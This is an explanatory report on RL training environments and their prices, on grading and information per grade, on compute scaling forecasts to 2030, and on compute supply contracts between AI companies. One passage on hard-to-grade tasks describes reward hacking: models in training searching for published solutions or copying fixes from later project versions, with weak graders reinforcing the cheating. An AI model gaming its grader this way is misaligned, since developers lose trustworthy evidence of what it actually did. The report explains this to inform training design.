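An RL environment is where a model practises during reinforcement learning, such as a copy of a code project or an imitation of a spreadsheet program. Each task has a prompt and a grader. For example, the prompt might ask the model to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a correct table. One spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

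In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments. Their article for Epoch AI gives rough prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the normal price |

Sellers of environments include specialised startups and companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. AI companies also build environments themselves, which saves them the sellers' margins and keeps their own training plans secret.

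Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. If all of that went on tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, it would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 80,000 questions to train R1 to reason. Money isn't the main obstacle, since $1 billion is small next to the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI alone expected to spend on research compute in 2026. Several people told Barber and Denain that quality was the hard part. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to check their work, and some of them quietly use AI to write the tasks.

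Bad tasks are also expensive to use. The startup Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute to train on each task, which can exceed the task's price. To get tasks of a useful difficulty, buyers often look for ones that the current model completes at least 2% to 3% of the time, and they may drop a task once the model completes it about 70% of the time.

DeepSeek has automated much of this work for programming. As *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes it, one AI agent picks a starting point in a public code project and designs a task. Another sets up the software and the tests, and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, and a separate one looks for mistakes in the task and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes through the checks again.

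DeepSeek attributes essentially all of the improvement it saw after pre-training to better data and environments, since it left the training algorithm unchanged. That is the company's own judgement, but it suggests compute can now replace some of the human labour in making programming tasks. The method still depends on code that a program can test, and DeepSeek also uses sessions recorded by its employees and partners.

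### Why are some tasks hard to grade?

A program can compare a number with the correct answer or run code against tests. A correct answer may rest on a wrong argument, and code that passes every test may still be hard to maintain, but these checks are quick, inexpensive and usually right.

Legal questions rarely have a single correct answer, and competent lawyers may disagree about them. A sensible business strategy can fail because of bad luck. A research project may take months to produce a result, and experts may then need years to decide whether the result mattered. The method DeepSeek used to train R1 would require a model to complete such a project 16 times before it could learn from any of the attempts.

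Developers can use a rubric to grade work like this. A rubric for legal memos on whether a tenant can leave early might give four points for finding the right clause, four for working out the notice period and two for dealing with the landlord's best objection. A second model, the judge, reads each memo and awards the points. This turns one vague question about quality into several narrower ones, but the judge can still get them wrong. A memo might cite a convincing but invented court case, and a judge that doesn't look it up would award the points anyway.

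A model in training will learn to exploit such weaknesses if doing so earns reward, which researchers call reward hacking. This happens even with automatic tests. Barber and Denain report that models have searched for published solutions, or looked in a project's later versions for the fix they were supposed to write. The people they interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of a good environment, although models' behavior had improved over the previous year.

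A weak grader's errors compound during training. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass, but only one solves the task and the other three exploit the same flaw in the grader. All four get the same reward, so the update encourages cheating three times as much as solving the task, and the model becomes even more likely to cheat on the next attempt.

### How much can a model learn from one grade?

A pass-or-fail grade conveys very little information. If the model passes a task with probability $p$, the grade conveys on average

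$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ \text{bits}.$$

A pass-or-fail result gives the most information on average, one bit, when the pass rate is 50%. It gives 0.81 bits at a pass rate of 25%, 0.14 bits at 2%, and none at 0% or 100%.

R1's answers to the physics questions described earlier averaged 14,698 tokens, and a grade would give the model at most one bit for each answer. In pre-training, the model gets a signal at every token, because it makes a prediction and then sees what the real text says. Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper puts the best achievable loss for one of its methods at 3.43, a measure of how surprising the real next token is. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 converts it to 4.9 bits. A passage as long as R1's answer would therefore provide

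$$14{,}698 \times 4.95 \approx 73{,}000\ \text{bits}.$$

This comparison overstates the value of pre-training. Larger models predict text better, so they get fewer bits of information from it, and many of those bits are details of little use elsewhere, such as someone's name or the choice between two synonyms. A grade, by contrast, measures something the developer cares about.

R1-Zero's training run had about 5.3 million attempts, so its correctness grades conveyed at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. A model could hardly have learned mathematics from nothing with so little information, but it was apparently enough to show which of the methods learned in pre-training led to correct answers.

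The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. An agent might write a million tokens over a day's work and still get only one bit of feedback at the end. The grade also doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. If a 40-step solution fails because of a slip in step 38, DeepSeek's method discourages the 37 good steps along with the bad one.

A rubric with scores from 0 to 10 can convey up to 3.5 bits, if the judge is reliable. Imitating successful attempts, as in *OriGent*, provides a signal at every token again. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said this kind of training was growing for tasks that combine reasoning with tool use. Imitation needs only one good attempt instead of a range of better and worse ones, but a person or a capable model must produce it first.

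## How far can training grow before 2030?

By 2030 a company could probably train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times as much as was used to train Grok 4 in the largest known training run. The training would need several gigawatts of power, probably at more than one site, and hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment. The supply of chips and power may well grow fast enough. It's less clear that companies will keep raising their spending so quickly, or that any of them will want to put so much computing into one model.

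### Four ceilings

In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which considered four possible limits on training. It estimated the largest training run each limit would allow in 2030, then looked for the lowest estimate.

| Limit | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
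| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The power estimate started from all US data centres, which Epoch AI expected to grow from 40 gigawatts to 90. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The company with the most AI power might have a third of that and put 80% of its share, about 8 gigawatts, into one training run.

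Epoch AI estimated data needs with the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model of about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. That is about twice the usable stock of public text, so Epoch AI relied on images and video for the rest. Reinforcement learning loosens this limit because the model generates most of the text it learns from.

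Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the tightest limit and chips the next. At the low end of its estimate of available power, the largest run would be ten times smaller. The 2 × 10²⁹ figure matches the existing trend, since the largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would reach that size after growing fourfold each year for six years. Epoch AI therefore found that nothing known would stop the trend, which is a weaker claim than that companies would follow it.

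### Steps that have to wait for each other

More chips speed up training only if they can share the work. Training runs each batch of text through the model's layers in order, then goes back through them to calculate how the parameters should change. The next batch can't start until the parameters have been updated.

Epoch AI estimated that each layer takes at least 110 microseconds per batch on a server with eight linked chips. Each layer requires four matrix multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Each multiplication takes about 14 microseconds, two-thirds of which is spent passing results between chips. If the work is spread over many servers, the time per layer rises to about 400 microseconds.

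Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but much less so beyond a certain size. Epoch AI assumed 60 million tokens per batch. At that size, a model with 700 trillion parameters would need 233 million batches, so a nine-month run would allow a tenth of a second for each. At 120 microseconds per layer, that is enough time for about 850 layers. The run would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is far below this limit. It would need about 14 million batches and, if layers increase with the cube root of model size as Epoch AI assumed, about 330 layers. Even at 400 microseconds per layer, the delays would add up to only three weeks.

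Those figures are for pre-training, where the model can process all the tokens in a text at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its attempts one token at a time, and *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) points out that it gets no feedback until an attempt is complete. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that writing attempts of up to 16,000 tokens took 84% to 91% of training time, partly because each update had to wait for the longest attempt in the batch. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of attempts by a model with 32 billion parameters typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

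Agents' attempts can be far longer. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, mentions attempts of millions of tokens. At 161 tokens per second, the fastest speed in the Vera Rubin tests described earlier, a million tokens take 1.7 hours. A 100-day run would have time for only about 1,400 updates, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. At the slower speed of 32 tokens per second, that falls to about 280. Buying more chips would let the model make more attempts at once, but wouldn't make any of them finish sooner.

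Developers can start the next attempts before an update is ready. But the model then learns from attempts made by an older version of itself, which *EfficientRollout* (2026) says can make training less stable. Epoch AI's latency ceiling does not account for any of this, so delays may limit reinforcement learning on long tasks well before they limit pre-training.

### One run, several sites

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can split a training run across several sites. Each site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of every batch. The sites then combine their calculated parameter changes, and all apply the same update before starting the next batch.

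Long distances between data centres need not prevent very large training runs. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop connecting data centres across the United States. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round the loop, and each update needs two trips. That still allows 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The amount of data is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, the sites have to send about twice the model's size at every update. Through one of the fastest network switches of 2024, this takes

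$$\frac{2 \times 16\ \text{trillion} \times 8\ \text{bits}}{51.2\ \text{trillion bits per second}} = 5\ \text{seconds}.$$

At that speed, the largest run possible in 300 days would be about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But companies can install many switches side by side, and switches are getting faster. Epoch AI expected connections about 80 to 400 times as fast by 2030, enough for at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The extra fibre would cost little compared with the chips.

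Google reported using several data centres to train Gemini Ultra. In June 2026, however, Epoch AI wrote that joining separate campuses into one training cluster was uncommon and had been demonstrated only below the scale of the largest runs.

Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread across sites. A site that only generates attempts needs an updated copy of the model from time to time and sends back text, which takes up only about 4 megabytes per million tokens. Long attempts slow training, but they also mean distant sites need to communicate less often.

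### How much power would the run need?

Suppose a site has 1 gigawatt of power and each chip needs 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. The site has room for 400,000 chips. If each can do 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 35% of that over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the site delivers

$$400{,}000 \times 5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 6 \times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

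That is 12 times as much as Grok 4. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 33 such sites, or 33 gigawatts. But chips are becoming more efficient. If they do 40% more work per watt each year, they will do 5.4 times as much per watt after five years, and the run will need about 6 gigawatts, which is within the range of 4 to 16 gigawatts given earlier.

Most of these inputs fit current equipment. Nvidia's GB300 does about 4.9 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Training with 16-bit numbers would halve the result. The power figure implies about a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, works out to about 1.1 million per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the site at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says its computing equipment can draw 946 megawatts, which comes to 1.3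 gigawatts after adding 40% for cooling and losses.

The utilisation of 35% may be slightly low. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated how many GPT-4-scale runs the largest site could complete in a month. That estimate implies a utilisation of just over 40%, if each run takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the site had the roughly 370,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI now attributes to the largest site of that time. On the other hand, 100 days may be too long. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) cites evidence that training runs had settled at around two months, and 60 days would reduce the site's output to 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

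The efficiency gain is the most doubtful input. An H100 uses about 1.7 kilowatts with everything included, so it does 1.2 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each watt. The chips in the example do 2 trillion, an improvement of about 70% over roughly three years, or 20% a year. If gains continue at that rate, the run will need 13 gigawatts in 2030 instead of 6. At 28% a year, the long-run average in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, it will need about 10.

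### Has the trend held?

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, forecast that training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year and reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It described this as 1,000 times the compute used to train the largest models of the time, but 10²⁹ FLOP is only 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

In November 2026 Epoch AI still put growth at fivefold a year, but that is an average since 2020, and recent growth has been less regular. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, ten times as much as the largest runs of the year before. Under the 2024 forecast of fourfold annual growth, runs would have reached that size only in spring 2026. But in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. If the largest run had grown four- to fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached between 3.6 and 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December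 2026.

Some newer models may well have used more training compute than Grok 4, but companies rarely publish these figures. The trend held until mid-2025, and too little information is public to say whether it has held since. According to Transformer, very large pre-training runs paused because companies were short of chips while they built new data centres and had found cheaper ways to improve their models.

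Satellite images and permits make data centres easier to track than training runs. The sites below are among the largest, measured by the power available to their computing equipment alone.

| Site | Users | November 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft, OpenAI | – | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
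| Hyperion | Meta | Not yet running | 1,632 MW in 2028 |

Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that capacity doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI expects no site to be clearly larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Growth should then catch up, with Hyperion reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028 if it opens on time.

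Under the worked example's assumptions, Colossus 2 could already complete a run of 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, almost twice what the trend requires. In early 2028, Hyperion could complete a run of 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, when the trend would require between 1.6 × 10²⁸ and 2.8 × 10²⁸. The largest sites are therefore just about keeping up with the trend, but only if a developer gives a whole site to one run, and companies usually have other uses for the chips.

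The 2024 forecast of 30 gigawatts of power for AI in the United States in 2030 was too low. The AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 already needed about that much, and American data centres are adding about 21 gigawatts in 2026, so the country has probably reached 30 gigawatts about four years early.

### What could slow it down?

With the chip speed, utilisation and duration from the example, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 33 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. The share of the world's chips that the run would occupy depends heavily on how fast that total grows:

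| Growth in world AI compute | Total at the end of 2029 | Share needed for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 790 million | 4% |
| 1.8-fold a year | 210 million | 16% |
| 1.5-fold a year | 100 million | 33% |

*AI in 2030* estimated that the largest runs of 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's AI compute while they were under way. At the current growth rate, one run would need less than twice that share. At 1.8-fold growth, it would need more than the 10% to 15% that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for all its work at the end of 2025.

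Which row is realistic depends largely on money. Capital spending by the five largest American cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, and each dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance every year. Together, these give the 2.5-fold annual growth in the first row. But the companies' cash from operations grows only about 23% a year. If spending slowed to that rate, the compute they buy would grow about 1.8-fold a year, as in the second row.

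The companies funding AI's growth can no longer pay for everything from their own cash, as Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that their combined capital spending overtook operating cash flow by the second quarter of 2026. They remain very profitable and can borrow or sell shares, but probably not enough to keep up this pace. The Next Web (2026) gives a consensus forecast of about $730 billion for AI capital spending in 2026. Growth of 70% a year would take that to about $6 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of current US economic output. It would also raise the power needed for AI chips to about 300 gigawatts by the end of 2029, even if efficiency improved by 40% a year.

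Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money isn't the immediate limit. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion to computing equipment and data centres for Anthropic, much of it before the company's revenue rose sharply, although Broadcom and Google agreed to cover some of the possible losses. This is good evidence about 2026 but not about 2030. Nvidia's chief executive has given an upper estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt for equipment, according to The Information. At that price, the equipment for a 6-gigawatt run would cost $300 billion. Someone would have to pay for it up front, although the run itself would cost much less because the developer could use the equipment for other work after the 100 days.

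Training runs may also stop getting longer. A developer that trains for too long risks losing to a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 2.9-fold, counting that third on a logarithmic scale.

The best reason to expect an earlier slowdown is that developers may prefer to use their compute for other things. The 2024 forecast assumed that a company could put 80% of its computing capacity into one run, but final training runs accounted for less than 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Experiments can improve many models, and serving users brings in money immediately. If money gets tighter, developers will have an obvious reason to postpone a giant run with uncertain benefits.

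The leading companies can expand their compute faster than the industry only for a while, because doing so requires taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while world capacity rose 2.6-fold in the latest year.

New regulation or a fall in investor confidence could slow growth more suddenly, while AI that automates much of AI research could speed growth up or slow it down. Without such a shock, a slowdown would probably mean a delay of a few years at most. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 4.5-fold a year. At threefold a year, the largest run would be about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then and reach 2 × 10²⁹ in mid-2032.

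## How does scarcity shape competition between AI companies?

Scarce computing capacity goes mostly to companies that promise to pay for it years in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so they compete for contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others, several of which are also rivals. A company that reserves too little has to limit its users or rent more at high prices, while one that reserves too much may owe more than it earns.

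### Who has the compute?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The companies that use the compute are often different ones. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers had the following at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented from cloud companies |
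| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide up the chips. DeepMind could have had between 1 million and 2.5 million.

Anthropic has been catching up since then. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. At the growth rates given earlier, fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in late 2027. Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity, though, because Anthropic paid unusually high prices for about half of the compute it used in the third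 quarter of 2026.

### How do companies reserve capacity?

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its prospectus describes its supply contracts in detail. The table combines the contract terms from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) with the updated minimum payments from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Until | How Anthropic can leave |
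|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a minimum amount for computing capacity even if it doesn't use it, but pays only as they deliver it. Advance payment is more common further up the supply chain, where some chip buyers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

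Suppliers also invest in their customers. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions. Amazon bought $5 billion and promised up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion and to sell Anthropic up to 2 gigawatts of chips, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. Anthropic gets money and chips from these deals, and the suppliers get a large customer and a share of its growth.

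Using several kinds of chip gives a company more suppliers to choose from. Anthropic runs its models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and processors from Nvidia and AMD. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip. This makes Anthropic less dependent on any one chip designer, but no less dependent on TSMC, which makes the processors for nearly all of them.

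OpenAI has also added suppliers, signing with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI forecast internally that its capacity would grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's capital plan involves about $600 billion.

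### Buying from a competitor

In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If Anthropic were renting nothing else, the price would be

$$\frac{\$15\ \text{billion}}{300{,}000 \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours}} \approx \$5.70$$

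per H100-equivalent per hour. OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill works out at only about $2, if its capacity grew steadily over the year. The true price for Anthropic is lower than $5.70 because the deal includes part of Colossus 2. If that part were as large as Colossus 1, the price would be about $2.85. Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

By October, the two companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Anthropic gets capacity quickly because the chips were already running, but SpaceX can also cancel on 90 days' notice. Before the expansion, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. SpaceX has the most reason to cancel when it can get a higher price elsewhere or needs the chips itself, which is also when Anthropic would find them hardest to replace.

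Google faces a similar conflict of interest on a larger scale. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their computing capacity equaled that of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. Google can therefore expand without buying every chip from Nvidia. But about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, and DeepMind has to share the rest with services such as search and advertising. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX.

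Google supplies Anthropic, a competitor, with chips that Google's own laboratory could use. Google earns rent from the chips and owns part of Anthropic, so if demand for AI keeps growing, it gains whichever laboratory uses them. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers may "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its plans from the capacity it orders.

Nvidia decides which customers get its chips first, and it has some freedom over which chips to make. In March 2026, when uncertainty about export rules held up sales of its older H200 to China, it moved production capacity at TSMC to its new Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and others had already ordered, according to CNAS. But Nvidia can only allocate the capacity TSMC gives it, and TSMC reserves some for customers with a long record of reliable orders, such as Apple, even if they pay less.

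### When does buying early pay?

An example with invented numbers shows what a company gains by committing early. The company signs a contract for 100 units of compute at $1 each, while its competitor waits and rents what it needs later, at the market price at that time. The third column assumes that the early buyer can rent out unused compute at the market price.

| What happens | Early buyer pays | With renting out | Late buyer pays |
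|---|---|---|---|
| Needs 120 units, market price $1.50 | $130 | $130 | $180 |
| Needs 80 units, market price $1.50 | $100 | $70 | $120 |
| Needs 50 units, market price $1.50 | $100 | $25 | $75 |
| Needs 80 units, market price $0.70 | $100 | $86 | $56 |

At a market price of $1.50, the early buyer spends less than the late buyer as long as it needs at least 67 units, so its demand can fall a third short of what it bought. If it can rent out the units it doesn't need at that price, it is $100 \times (1.50 - 1) = \$50$ better off than the late buyer however little it needs. SpaceX is in roughly this position, since it owns large data centres and has found a customer willing to pay a lot to use them. A company that rents its compute can rent out what it doesn't need only if its contract allows it.

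Buying capacity early is most dangerous when demand disappoints across the whole industry, because the market price falls too and the buyer is stuck with expensive capacity it can't easily resell. An early buyer is much better protected when only its own demand falls short.

Anthropic's recent accounts show the cost of buying compute late. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) reports that $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter compute came from short-term deals, which the company says cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts. If the premium was 50%, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra that quarter. Its compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Paying the premium was probably still better than turning customers away.

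Anthropic was cautious because a company has to order its capacity before it knows how fast its revenue will grow. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief financial officer, Rao, on how small differences in monthly growth compound into "very, very different outcomes". After 18 months, revenue is 5.6 times as high if it grows 10% a month and 12.4 times as high if it grows 15% a month.

OpenAI bought compute more aggressively than Anthropic, and in April 2026 it presented its larger supply to investors as an advantage. But Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that this spending had reduced demand for OpenAI's shares. Quartz reported that Anthropic's share of US business spending on AI had risen to 40%, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%. A larger supply evidently didn't guarantee more business customers, though the shortage may have stopped Anthropic from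 gaining more.

### What if Anthropic has now bought too much?

By November, Anthropic had commitments of about $895 billion. Published totals start at $542 billion and vary with the date and whether they include equipment leases and conditional deals. The amount due soon is more informative. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was just under $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. If revenue stopped growing, these payments would take all of it.

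Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with it than it has committed to spend on compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract.

Anthropic could survive a bad year. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, and the share sale raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic could also end the SpaceX deal, its largest monthly bill. But that would leave it with less capacity if demand recovered, and payments under its other contracts rise in 2028.

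### What did users notice?

AI companies have openly blamed a lack of compute for limits on their products. In November 2025, Altman said that OpenAI and others had to limit use and hold back new features and models because of "such a severe compute constraint". In March 2026, Anthropic made subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster on weekday mornings, US Pacific time, "to manage growing demand". Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told investors that demand exceeded their supply. Most of these statements, which CNAS collected, come from executives who had reason to tell investors that demand was strong. The usage limits are better evidence because they annoyed paying customers. Outages are harder to interpret, since software faults can cause them too.

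Some ways of saving compute are less visible. Scientific American describes how ChatGPT's automatic mode chooses which model answers each question, so that easy questions don't get long, expensive reasoning. Anthropic started giving some users a smaller model by default. Subscriptions make the compute shortage worse, because a customer who pays a flat $20 a month has no financial reason to use less.

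Shortages also affect research, because a chip that is serving customers can't run experiments. Strong demand for one model can therefore delay the next. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's most intense internal discussions were about who gets compute.

### Why did old chips become more expensive?

Chip rental prices normally fall as better chips arrive, but in 2026 they rose. Silicon Data's index for Nvidia's B200 went from about $4.40 an hour in January to $5.04 in mid-March, according to CNAS, and Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices overall had risen about 30% that year. Even the H100 cost more to rent than it had several years before.

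The price of an old chip depends on whether newer ones are available. If a new chip rents for $6 an hour and does the work of three old ones, nobody should pay more than $2 an hour for an old one while new ones are available. When new chips are sold out, the alternative to an old chip is no chip at all, so a company that can earn $4 an hour from an old chip will pay up to $4 an hour for it.

Patel argues that H100s gain value as software improves, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of the interview discussed earlier. A better model running on the same chip can do work that customers will pay more for. Companies also keep old equipment longer. Meta extended the planned life of some older data centres because it couldn't get new servers fast enough.

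The rise in H100 rents may not last. According to Epoch AI's index, a GB300 does the work of about 25 H100s when running agents, so H100 rents could fall a long way once newer chips are easy to get. This matters to lenders because they often accept chips as security for loans.

### Is money the real limit?

An August 2026 study by Epoch AI describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of TPUs without paying for them up front.

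A company created for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Broadcom then has to cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | If Anthropic stops paying |
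|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Repaid early, with Broadcom's support |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid early, with Broadcom's support |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last, without support |

Some investors were therefore willing to lend against only Anthropic's promise and the chips, but they wanted 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion of debt, that would be $660 million a year. Broadcom's support is worth somewhat less than that to the lenders, because part of the difference reflects the order of repayment.

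Five data centres for Anthropic have similar arrangements. Their developers borrowed $15.2 billion. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings on Anthropic's behalf, and Google agreed to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer in return.

Companies that sell compute instead see capital as the main bottleneck, according to an article in The Information about a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. All three companies have to borrow heavily to build. On 25 October, Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely" closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. His claim calls for some caution because his company competes with these firms for customers.

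According to Anthropic's prospectus, about $214 billion of its commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier getting finance, buildings or permits, or involve deals that can be cancelled. For example, $34.9 billion of its deal with Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its building. Nscale, another supplier, has promised only its best efforts to find the money. Anthropic warns that if credit becomes scarce, its suppliers may deliver capacity late, at a higher price or not at all.

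These positions are compatible, because Anthropic could raise $81 billion from shareholders weeks after Musk's post while a small cloud company might struggle to borrow at all. A shortage of money can then limit Anthropic indirectly, if its suppliers can't afford to build. Epoch AI's study is weak evidence about how lenders would behave in a downturn, because it covers one very successful company and loans arranged mostly before the autumn.

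Critics also worry about circular deals, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. This can make demand look stronger than it is. Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic are large, but most of what Anthropic must pay them has to come from customers and other investors. Amazon's 2026 investment could reach $20 billion, which is 18% of the $110 billion Anthropic must pay it. Google's could reach $30 billion, or 25% of the minimum Anthropic must pay Google.

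The greater danger is that one failure would cause several losses at once. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Google could lose a major customer, much of the value of its Anthropic shares and the money it had guaranteed to lenders, and Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion. Their support makes loans to Anthropic safer for lenders by moving much of the risk to companies that already depend on Anthropic's success.

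### What happens to everyone else?

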